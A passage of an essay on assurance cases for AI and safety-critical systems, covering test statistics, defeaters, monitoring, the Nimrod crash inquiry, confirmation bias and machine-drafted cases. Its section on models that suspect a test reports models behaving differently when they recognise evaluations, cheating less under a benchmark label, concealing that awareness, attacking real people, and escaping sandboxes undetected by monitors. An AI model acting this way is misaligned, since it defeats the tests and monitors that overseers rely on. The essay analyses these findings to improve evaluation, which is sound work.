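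The same result looks even weaker as a forecast. If the team starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance that the next 300 uses will also be free of failures is 301/601, or just over 50%. Engineers usually have some reason to expect failures to be rare, so this starting point is too pessimistic for most tools. The team should then state that reason in the case, where others can check it, because the forecast depends heavily on it.

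All these figures assume that the tests are independent and that the tool will be used in conditions like those of the tests. Three hundred readings from 30 patients are not 300 independent tests, because if the tool misjudges a patient once, it may well misjudge that patient all ten times. The evidence about small groups is also much weaker than the bound for all patients suggests. If only 15 of the 300 patients spoke little English, finding no errors among those 15 would still leave an upper bound of about 18% on the tool's error rate for such patients. A case that makes a claim about a small group should give the bound for that group.

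The calculation also doesn't show whether a bound of 1% is good enough. That depends partly on how many patients nurses miss without the tool, and partly on what the hospital does with a low score. A missed warning is less dangerous if nurses still make their usual rounds than if the hospital uses the score to send people home.

### Is it a strength that new evidence can overturn a case?

Burr and Leslie anticipate the complaint that their cases are defeasible, or open to being overturned by later objections, and answer that this is "a feature (and not a bug)". They argue that the social effects of many technologies become clear only in use, so a method that ignored this uncertainty would be arrogant. Because a case stays open to objection, a team also has a reason to involve the people affected, build the case in stages, and keep considering different visions of a desirable future.

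This is a convincing reply to the demand for certainty. A team that believed it had proved its tool fair would have little reason to monitor it or plan for its withdrawal. If the team knows its claim is provisional, it can specify in advance what would overturn the claim, such as a ten-point difference between districts in the share of patients the tool misses.

But the reply doesn't help anyone, such as a hospital board, decide when the evidence is sufficient to deploy a system. A case is defeasible whether it is based on one nurse's favourable remark or on 300,000 tests. The benefits that Burr and Leslie list concern how a team works and how it treats other people, so they aren't enough for that decision either.

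Some simple decision theory shows why no single standard of proof would do. Suppose that using the tool brings a benefit B if the conclusion of the case is true and a harm H if it is false, both compared with not using it. A board that wants the best result on average should go ahead only if its confidence p satisfies

p > H / (B + H)

The board needs more than 50% confidence if the harm would be as large as the benefit, and more than 95% if it would be nineteen times as large. So 60% confidence could justify trying a tool that schedules routine appointments, but would fall far short for one that decides who leaves intensive care. The formula puts benefit and harm on one scale and ignores who benefits and who is harmed. Porter and colleagues' work on PRAISE gives good reasons to object to both simplifications, but the formula still shows that how much evidence is enough depends on what happens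 if the case is wrong.

The reply is weakest where the harm is irreversible. In such cases, a promise to revise the argument later doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence now. If the tool gives a dying woman a low score, the team can correct its case before the next patient arrives, but the correction won't help her. A hospital can't make leaked records private again. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies.

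Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can still correct once they learn more. The hospital could begin by running the tool silently, so that it scores real patients but staff don't see the scores. Its failures would then harm nobody. After 3,000 independent silent uses without a serious failure, the bound would be about 0.1%, and the evidence would come from the hospital's own patients. Silent running can't show how staff respond to the tool, so the next stage could be one ward where nurses see the scores but keep making their usual checks.

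Some systems can't be deployed in stages, and early stages may be too small to reveal rare disasters. In either case, a team can leave a margin for error. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the riskiest models to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. These margins must account for the limits of the assessment and the changes that might follow it. If the hospital will tolerate a failure rate of at most 1%, a bound of 1% leaves no margin, but a bound of 0.1% leaves room for patients who differ somewhat from those in the test. Somebody still has to choose the margin's size. If even a generous margin can't cover a plausible and irreversible harm, the right conclusion is not to deploy.

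### The search for defeaters

One way to decide whether a case is strong enough is to look for reasons to doubt it. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, develops this idea. It calls these reasons defeaters and argues that confidence in a claim should grow as people find and eliminate them.

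Someone shakes a light bulb, hears no rattle from a broken filament, and concludes that the bulb works. A critic could challenge this argument in three ways. Showing that the bulb doesn't light would rebut the claim. Pointing out that the listener is hard of hearing would undermine the evidence. Objecting that the bulb is an LED, which has no filament to rattle, would undercut the step from evidence to claim, because the silence would be real but irrelevant.

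The triage team could look for the same kinds of doubt about its claim that the tool is no more likely to miss patients who have had poor access to diagnosis:

| What the doubt attacks | Possible defeater | How the team could investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Staff have seen several such patients collapse without a warning | Compare incident reports with the tool's scores |
| The evidence | Some patients in the test were also in the training data | Match the patient numbers in the two sets |
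| The step between them | The hospital records deterioration less often in poorer patients | Repeat the comparison using deaths and cardiac arrests |

Goodenough and colleagues record progress as the number of defeaters, or doubts, eliminated out of the number identified. Reading this as a percentage would be a mistake, because a team that identified twenty doubts and answered eighteen has probably learned much more about its system than a team that identified three and answered them all. The record is useful mainly because it shows that the first team has two doubts left and which ones they are.

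Searching for defeaters can't reveal a doubt that nobody thinks of, and a developer that wants to release a product may be drawn to doubts it can easily answer. But the search still helps, because a team that starts from its claim tends to collect documents that support it. Having to write "unless" after each claim makes the team more likely to notice gaps in its evidence, such as having run all its tests on weekdays.

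Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to their revised approach to assurance cases, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later papers. They want each step of an argument to be deductive, so that the narrower claims establish the broader one. If they don't, the author has to add the missing claim or record the gap as a doubt. Burr and Leslie, following Toulmin, allow steps that only make the broader claim probable. The stricter rule makes a case longer, but it makes doubts about the links between claims explicit.

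Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. A run of 300 tests without a failure does this fairly well. A tool that fails once in a thousand uses would pass them all about 74% of the time, and one that fails once in a hundred would do so about 5% of the time, so the result is about fifteen times as likely with the better tool. The minutes of a friendly meeting about fairness are weak evidence, because they would read much the same whether or not the tool was fair.

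Bloomfield and Rushby also set a standard for when to stop, which they call indefeasibility. It is closer to what Burr and Leslie want than its name suggests. The people responsible must have looked for doubts so thoroughly that they no longer expect new information to change their decision, but they don't have to prove that the system can't fail. They can leave some doubts unresolved, provided they record them and judge the resulting risk acceptable.

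This answer is more useful to a hospital board, because the board can ask which open doubts would change its vote if they proved correct, and send the team back to investigate those. This is still a judgement, and a complacent board will reach it too soon. If harm would be irreversible, the board should also ask who has tried hardest to show the case wrong, and how long they had.

### Updating the case from monitoring

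After release, the team finds defeaters mainly by monitoring the system rather than by imagining what could go wrong. For each claim that could go out of date, the case should include a measurement, the result that would make the team withdraw the claim, and the name of the person who must act.

Small patient numbers make it hard to detect a decline in the tool's performance. Suppose 20 patients from group B deteriorate each quarter and the tool normally catches 80% of them, or 16. The team decides to raise an alarm if it catches 12 or fewer. Chance alone would set off this alarm in about 3% of quarters, which seems tolerable. But if the tool's true catch rate fell to 60%, the alarm would not go off in about 42% of quarters, so a serious decline could go unnoticed for half a year. The team could pool its data with other hospitals or accept more false alarms. Either way, the assurance case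 should state how long a dangerous change might last before anyone noticed it.

A successful tool also makes its own predictions look less accurate. In the test, 32 of the 38 patients flagged in group A went on to deteriorate. If nurses act on the flags and prevent half of those emergencies, the records will show that only 16 of the 38 deteriorated, and the flag will appear to be right 42% of the time instead of 84%. A team that mistook this fall for drift might withdraw a tool that was saving lives. Monitoring data therefore need a warrant, as test data do, and the team has to record what the nurses did after each flag to tell whether the tool is getting worse or preventing emergencies.

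Software can help keep a large case up to date. Burr and Leslie mention tools that notify developers when a document behind a claim changes, and research on cases that partly update themselves. They also worry that developers who automate too much of their testing and documentation will lose touch with the project and produce too much paperwork. It is sensible to let software mark a claim as out of date and have a person decide whether it still holds.

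Methods for monitoring advanced AI are still immature. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found broad agreement on the need to monitor AI systems after deployment, but few established practices, validated methods or even common terms. A case for an advanced AI system therefore needs evidence that the monitoring would detect the failure in question, not just a commitment to monitor.

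### Models that suspect a test

The triage tool at least gives the same score for the same measurements in a test and on the ward. The most capable general-purpose models may behave differently in a test, because they can often recognise one. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, in which people may change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. A model might hide a dangerous ability or act more cooperatively than it would in ordinary use.

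On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, published findings on how easily people can still oversee them. Developers typically use one model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes down (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

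In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or change what it does. Still, the finding weakens a warrant that most test evidence needs, that the model behaves the same way when it thinks the consequences are real. Applying Bloomfield and Rushby's question about evidence shows how serious this could be. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would pass as easily as a model that always behaved well, so the result would barely distinguish between them. Running more tests would not help, because even 300,000 clean runs would set a bound only on failures in situations that the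 model takes for tests.

Experiments on whether behaviour really changes have had mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable situations in actual use. The tests gave agents long tasks in which they encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. The correct purpose and an incorrect purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions.

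*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found the more worrying pattern in a smaller experiment, which gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single artificial task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative.

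If those rates were accurate, an evaluator who ran the task 20 times with the extra line would have a 23% chance of seeing no cheating. Without the line, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000. An assurance case could therefore accurately cite 20 runs without cheating, even though the model would cheat a third of the time when nobody mentioned a benchmark.

Evaluators can't correct for this unless they know how large the effect is and in which direction it goes. Using tools that examine a model's internal workings, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But its report gave little or no estimate of how the choices differed, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

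The model's written reasoning won't always reveal that it recognizes a test, either. O'Brien reports AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of that model that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

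Developers shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought that nothing was real. During AISI's own testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that it is in a simulation.

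A team that builds a case on tests of such a model should therefore defend the warrant explicitly. It could run the same tasks with and without signs that the model is being tested, and report the difference. It could also compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, though before release it would have such records only for earlier models or a limited trial. If the differences are small, the test evidence keeps most of its value. If they are large or unknown, the team should limit its claim to how the model behaved in the tests.

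Cautious release and close monitoring, the usual remedy, are also less secure than they were. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for models AISI had tested earlier. The tested version had its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

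A case can rely less on the model's good behaviour if it is based on the limits around the model. The team could show, for instance, that an assistant in a clinic has no means of changing a prescription, whether or not it suspects it is being tested. O'Brien notes that test awareness is much less central to evaluations of such controls, because they often examine whether the whole arrangement can contain a model's risks rather than directly measuring the model's inclinations.

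## Can a case be trusted when the developer writes it?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft on a routine mission over Afghanistan, caught fire in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod about eighteen months earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

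### How the Nimrod safety case failed

The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives the most likely cause as fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a bay beside a tank, and ignited on a hot-air duct. Three design decisions had created the danger: the original duct in about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The bay had no automatic fire suppression and the crew couldn't reach it. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the manufacturer, BAE Systems, as saying the cause "will never finally be determined". But British and American military and civil investigators agreed on the main findings.

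BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and an MOD project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately withheld how many hazards it had left open. The MOD team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The MOD team then rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said they should have graded an explosion in the bay higher than "improbable".

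Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In Toulmin's terms, the warrant was that an aircraft with a long record of safe flying will keep flying safely. The obvious rebuttals were that the Nimrod was ageing, that engineers had modified it, and that the RAF was using it more heavily than before. A duct on another Nimrod ruptured in November 2004, while the case was still in progress.

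### What a better document could have prevented

No format can stop a company from concealing unfinished work or an adviser from signing a report unread. The people involved are responsible for those faults, and the organisation around them is partly responsible too. The chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* in Haddon-Cave's review describes how the MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased its workload. He thought this partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them.

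Other faults came from the industry's habits in writing safety cases. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a lecture to nuclear engineers, lists a dozen weaknesses of military safety cases. Consultants made the documents long to justify their invoices. The cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as originally designed rather than in their current condition. Their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe.

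These habits made the misconduct easier. A busy official reading a thick report can miss that two-fifths of the hazards are still open. If the first page had listed the open hazards, BAE Systems would have found it harder to skip them in a meeting, and nobody could have signed that page without seeing them.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, but he recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The armed forces and their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for the crews who flew and maintained the aircraft. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that the old case existed.

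Each of these remedies has a drawback. A short case leaves out detail that a specialist reviewer needs, so that detail has to be easy to find elsewhere. In-house authors know the aircraft better than consultants do, but they may also have more reason to want it to fly. The new name takes almost no effort to adopt but probably achieves the least, because a team that believes its aircraft is safe can say so under any title.

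Haddon-Cave also commended an article by Tim Kelly that describes seven traps for authors. The team behind the hospital triage tool could fall into all of them:

| Kelly's trap | What the triage team might do |
|---|---|
| The apology | Explain why a known fault is acceptable, to avoid redesigning the tool |
| The document as the aim | Treat the case as finished once every box has text in it |
| Approximation to the truth | Claim to have dealt with every source of bias, and cite a log where several remain open |
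| Routine | Reuse the argument from its last project with a few names changed |
| Shelf-ware | File the case where no nurse will ever see it |
| Imbalance of skills | Appoint someone to write the case and nobody to attack it |
| The illusion of pictures | Impress the hospital board with a large coloured diagram |

### Leveson on confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases encourage the kind of complacency the Nimrod team showed. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. As Hawkins summarises her objection, a team that starts from the conclusion that its system is safe will look for evidence that supports it and tend to ignore evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

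Leveson (2014) prefers rules that tell a company what to do. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list thread among safety engineers, she argued that a company following a required process can't choose what to tell the regulator, and so can't leave out the bad news. She added that regulators who can evaluate any argument a company might devise are hard to find. In her experience, some of the American companies promoting safety cases mainly wanted to escape strict procedures. Andrew Rae, another participant, took her to mean that the regulator may also adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when its job is to oppose them.

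Several engineers disagreed. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied that every regime is vulnerable because the developer always selects the evidence for the regulator. A company can run a required test and produce beautiful paperwork without learning much about its product. A post in a later thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, made a similar point about assessors, who read the same sort of documents under either system and should be prone to the same errors. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University argued that "confirmation bias" properly means only acting on a belief and coming to hold it more strongly as a result. Leveson answered that psychologists don't define it that way. She seems to be right about the term, and the problem would be just as serious whatever it was called.

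White (2014), who had written several safety cases, accepted that authors set out to argue that a system is safe, but pointed out that they can claim only what the evidence supports. This protects readers from unsupported claims, but it doesn't help when nobody has collected the relevant evidence, such as error rates for patients who speak little English.

Chambers is right that a required test can be done badly, but his reply doesn't refute Leveson's main point. A fixed list of tests takes away the developer's choice of what to examine, even if it can't guarantee the quality of the examination. However, a fixed list covers only the dangers known when it was written. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum set of tests, insisting on seeing every result, and leaving the developer to argue for the rest. Some projects would then have to pay for tests that produce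 no useful information.

Some defenders of safety cases accept a good deal of Leveson's criticism. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reject the complaint that teams write safety cases only at the end of a project, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) goes further, writing that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case untainted by confirmation bias.

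### Making the author look for bad news

If authors find what they are looking for, one remedy is to have them look for hazards first. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes that engineers first use standard methods of hazard analysis, which are meant to show that hazards exist, and then build the safety argument from what they found. The triage team could similarly spend its first month trying to show that the tool would treat some patients unfairly. The drawback is that anyone who reviews the case has to understand hazard analysis.

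Hawkins has developers stop after each round of argument, list the serious challenges to what they have just written, and choose a response to each. They can rebut it, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence, add a claim about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor it. In the insulin pump example, one challenge is that users might modify the pump. The developers rebut it with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Another challenge is that users might ignore the guide. No factory test can settle this, so the developers need training records and audits from actual use. Hawkins advises keeping a record of the challenges that fail, so that readers can see what the team considered.

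This takes time, and the author is still the one challenging the case. *Assurance 2.0* proposes a more adversarial version called a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite of the main claim. For the triage tool, someone would use the team's own data to argue that the tool will make healthcare less fair. Writing a good countercase could take as much work as writing the original case. If a junior colleague wrote a weak one to avoid embarrassing the boss, it would be worse than having none, because the team could cite it as proof that it had tried to challenge its own case.

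*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes constructing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, in which developers are expected to make the strongest argument for safety they can. Lawyers are expected to do the same in court, which works because another lawyer argues the other side. If nobody has the job of arguing against the developer, readers should trust the safety case less.

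### When the author chooses what "fair" means

The author of an ethical claim can decide what counts as success as well as whether it has been achieved. The Nimrod team did not have this freedom, because people could dispute how likely a fire on board was, but not whether it would be bad. In the triage team's test, the tool had equal error rates in both groups, but its warnings were less reliable in one of them. The team can call the tool fair by choosing to compare error rates. If a critic cites the less reliable warnings, the team will reply that this isn't what it meant by fairness.

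Choosing the measure after seeing the results makes success much easier. Suppose an unfair tool has a 30% chance of passing any one measure of fairness by luck. If the team can pick from four measures, and the results are independent of each other, the chance that the tool passes at least one is

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 0.76

Real fairness measures are mathematically linked, so the true figure would differ, but every extra measure gives the team another chance to pass. The team needn't lie or even notice what it is doing, because it may sincerely believe that the measure its tool passed is the most convincing one.

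Dated versions of the case would show that the team had switched measures, but only if it can't alter them later. The team should therefore file its chosen measure with someone outside the project, such as the hospital's ethics committee, before the test. This makes honest changes awkward, because a team that switches after learning something important from nurses will look as if it did so to get a better result. A stricter rule would be to publish the results on every common measure. Companies will probably resist, because even a good tool can look unfair on some measures.

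The team could instead let patients or a regulator define the goal. That removes the conflict of interest, but it takes longer, and a single definition for all hospitals may not suit any of them well.

### Ethics washing and an argument that nobody reads

Ethics washing means using talk of ethics as public relations cover for a questionable practice. Burr and Leslie consider the worry that a company could use ethical assurance in this way. They admit that it is unsatisfying to reply that people can misuse any tool, so they give two other replies. First, when an argument is open to criticism, people are more likely to notice its gaps, and can then improve it or use the law to hold the organisation to account. Second, a team can't get away with a superficial exercise, because it must document how its actions connect to its justifications throughout the project.

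The second part claims too much. The Nimrod team produced four years of documents, and the exercise was still superficial. Burr and Leslie discuss the Nimrod case themselves and partly blame the organisation's culture. They add that assurance works only in organisations that take care to build a better one. That is plausible, but it means the method will do least for organisations with poor cultures, which need it most.

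The first part depends on who can see the argument. If a company keeps its case private, the public can't criticise it, so the reply fails for the public. A private record may still be useful later. BAE Systems' own papers recorded that the company had left H73 open, so Haddon-Cave could show that it had. An author who expects an inquiry to read the file one day has a reason to be careful, though a company's lawyers might instead advise people to write less down.

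Publication doesn't solve the problem by itself. Burr and Leslie cite *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), in which Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford examine the limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. An organisation can hide something by disclosing too much, like a company that hands over large amounts of evidence just before a court case. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out whether it matters. Ananny and Crawford question whether openness creates trust, because they found little research confirming that it does.

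Suppose the hospital publishes a case with 200 claims, each of which takes half an hour to check. Checking the whole case would take 100 hours, or 25 weeks for two volunteers from a patients' group who each have two free hours a week. By then the hospital might have updated the tool. If the hospital had published the diagram but withheld the test reports, the volunteers could criticise the reasoning but would have to take the evidence on trust.

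Setting out an argument openly makes it easier to challenge only for people who can get the evidence, understand it, find the time and make the team respond. A hospital could help by putting its worst results and unresolved doubts on the first page, in plain language, and by paying someone whom patients trust to read the rest. Disclosing weaknesses is probably a bigger drawback than the fee, because it gives material to competitors and to people who want to sue. In some systems, such as fraud detection, it would also help people cheat.

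### What an independent reviewer has to do

Burr and Leslie suggest using independent auditors when a team has good reason to keep evidence private. But the Nimrod safety case shows that independence alone is not enough. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, never clarified its role, sent someone who was not properly briefed to the critical handover meeting, and failed to ask intelligent questions there.

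A very modest check would have exposed the problem. If 40% of the entries in a hazard log are open, a reviewer who looks at ten of them at random has less than a 1% chance of finding none:

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

Subtler faults take more work to find. If 10 of the 200 pieces of evidence in a case are defective, a reviewer who examines 20 at random has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. Examining 50 reduces this to about 5%. Besides a signature, a reviewer's report should therefore include what the reviewer read, how they selected it and which tests they repeated.

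Reviewers can also examine the wrong thing. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, later investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. In evidence quoted by Haddon-Cave, a former railway inspector told Cullen that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. Auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen reported this several years before QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod's safety case.

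*Assurance 2.0* describes competent outside reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but notes that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. Involving them earlier creates a different problem, because a reviewer who has advised a team for a year will later be judging the results of that advice. The safest arrangement is for one expert to advise and another, chosen by someone other than the developer, to decide. That doubles the demand for people who understand both medicine and machine learning, and Leveson's doubts about finding enough capable regulators apply here too. A few AI companies have begun to let in outside evaluators during development, but a hospital with a small budget can't expect the same service.

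### Hidden harms and missing evidence

A reviewer who checks every claim in a case may still overlook a harm that the case never mentions. Thomas and colleagues (2024) point to harms hidden in the development of AI, which happen before anyone uses the finished system. For the triage tool, these might include distress among contract workers who label disturbing medical notes, environmental damage from the computing, or the use of patients' records without their consent. The team's top-level goal covers only the use of the tool by professionals in one hospital, so the team could leave out all of these harms without making a false statement.

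The easiest remedy is a statement of scope that lists the groups and stages of development the case does not cover and explains why. Readers would then know what is missing, but the workers would be no better off. A regulator could require at least one claim, with evidence, for each stage from collecting the data to withdrawing the system. That would make the case longer, and a hospital has no practical way to inspect a labelling office on another continent.

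The missing evidence often belongs to another company. Burr and Leslie note that teams increasingly build on models trained by others. They suggest dividing a case into modules, so that each organisation argues for its own part, and consider contracts that would make suppliers legally accountable for their claims. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write that even in ordinary safety engineering, whether modular cases will be widely adopted remains an open question.

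The modules also have to fit together. Suppose a supplier truthfully claims that its language model summarises the notes of adult patients accurately, and the hospital uses it in a children's ward. Each organisation might have a sound argument for its own part, but the combined system could still be dangerous. Long supply chains make such mismatches harder to spot. Chambers recalled working on Taiwan's high-speed railway for a company five levels below the rail authority, and found that the larger a project grew, the less anyone could see of what was happening.

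A contract lets the hospital sue the supplier after a patient is harmed, but to prevent harm the hospital needs to see the evidence beforehand. An independent examiner could inspect the supplier's records and publish a summary for all buyers, which would spread the cost and protect trade secrets. But the supplier has to agree, and a single hospital has little power to insist. If the supplier refuses, the hospital's team can test the model on its own patients and limit its claims to what those tests show, or buy a different product.

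### Whose objections count

Burr and Leslie expect participation by affected people to help guard against ethics washing. It can do so only if the participants have some power over the project, because their concerns can otherwise be dismissed, as happened with the Nimrod. A 1998 review of the fleet's airworthiness warned of the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, but notes of an MOD meeting describe its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Ten years later, Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from ordinary staff at the base.

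People with more authority had decided that what the crews said did not count as evidence. Something similar could happen in a hospital. A consultant's opinion that the tool is fair may go into the case as expert judgement, while a cleaner's remark that patients can't understand the nurses' explanations is never written down. Senior railway executives told Cullen they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases were.

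Aircrews and the MOD both wanted the aircraft to land safely, but people affected by an AI project may want it to stop, while the team that convenes them has a strong interest in going ahead. The team usually decides whom to invite, sets the agenda and writes the minutes. It can use these powers politely and still get the answer it wanted. Burr and Leslie recommend dialogue that builds consensus, which may put pressure on whoever is least confident or most dependent on the hospital. The team can then cite that consensus as a warrant, which makes ethics washing more convincing.

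To prevent this, participants could choose their own representatives, receive payment for their time, and have the money to hire an adviser who doesn't work for the team. Anyone who disagrees could choose how their objection is worded in the case. All this is slow and expensive, and the best-organised groups would still have an advantage. Recording an objection also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, as the 1998 review found. Somebody outside the team, such as the hospital board, has to be able to delay the project until the team has answered the objection.

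### Cases drafted by language models

Haddon-Cave complained of consultants who wrote safety cases for aircraft they might never have visited. In some firms, secretaries had prepared the documents. A language model can now produce much better written text of the same kind in minutes, so readers can no longer infer from a long and careful document that somebody at least spent time on the problem.

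Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that safety cases may work partly by prompting engineers to understand their system better, which might not happen if software wrote the case, even if its draft contained no errors. The operator of a North Sea platform noticed the platform's long stretches of unprotected pipework while writing a safety case. An engineer who approves a finished draft has much less reason to inspect the pipes. However, Burr and Leslie accept that ethical assurance may be too demanding for small organisations, and some of them may produce no case at all without a machine's draft.

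Researchers are also using language models to criticise cases. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses them to find defeaters. *LLMs as judges* (2025), cited in *Defeater Cards* (2026), works towards automatic review of cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. Using a model to criticise a case is safer than using it to draft one, because an engineer can dismiss a foolish objection in a few minutes, while a persuasive false claim in a draft may go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt.

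Letting the same model write and review a case would be risky. Suppose a draft has ten serious gaps, and a reviewer with none of the writer's blind spots would catch 80% of them, leaving two. A model reviewing its own draft may be unable to detect six of the gaps for the same reason it left them. Catching 80% of the other four would still leave about seven gaps in total.

A fair test of a machine-drafted case has to check whether the evidence supports the claims, as well as the case's form. A model can easily give every goal a supporting claim and every claim a document, but the document may not support the claim. Researchers could plant known faults in otherwise sound cases, such as a test on the wrong patients or a hazard missing from the log, and count how many a model finds and how many false alarms it raises. They should give human experts the same cases for comparison.

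Until a team has results like these for the model it uses, its engineers should write the main claims and warrants themselves and use the model only to search for contrary evidence and missing hazards. The hospital could also ask a named engineer to explain any warrant aloud without consulting the document. These precautions take up most of the time the model would have saved.

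## What has its use on real projects shown?

The triage tool, the insulin pump and the robo-taxi service are imaginary examples. They help explain the method, but to find out whether writing a case leads to a better system, somebody has to try it on a real project and report what happened, especially whether the case changed any decision. Researchers have published several applications since 2022, but most are illustrations or workshops, and only a few involve people who were building or running a working system.

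### Two illustrations: hiring software and a diabetes tool

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, begin with what the users of a system require of it. To find those requirements, they adapt a form of hazard analysis devised by Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. The analyst lists the losses that people would find unacceptable and works back to their causes. For a system that has to explain its outputs, one chain runs as follows:

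1. **Loss:** users can't find out why the system made a choice.
2. **Hazard:** the system gives a wrong explanation.
3. **Possible cause:** the developers generated the explanations from unsuitable data.
4. **Requirement:** the data used to check the explanations must resemble the data the system will really receive.
5. **Verification:** a black-box test, which examines the system's behaviour without looking inside it.

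On the E-LENS web platform, the developer answers a checklist of questions based on such requirements and supplies evidence. An ethics expert comments on each answer until satisfied, and the question then turns green. A regulator can still send the work back for correction after that.

Zhou and Chen apply this approach to software that shortlists job applicants. They present the example as evidence that the approach works, but they report no participants, measured results or changed decisions. By "users" they mean the people who rely on the software's output, such as recruiters. Rejected applicants could appear only as members of the general public, whom Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of who depends on whom. The example requires freedom from gender bias, but an applicant might have asked for something else, such as having a person reread the rejected applications.

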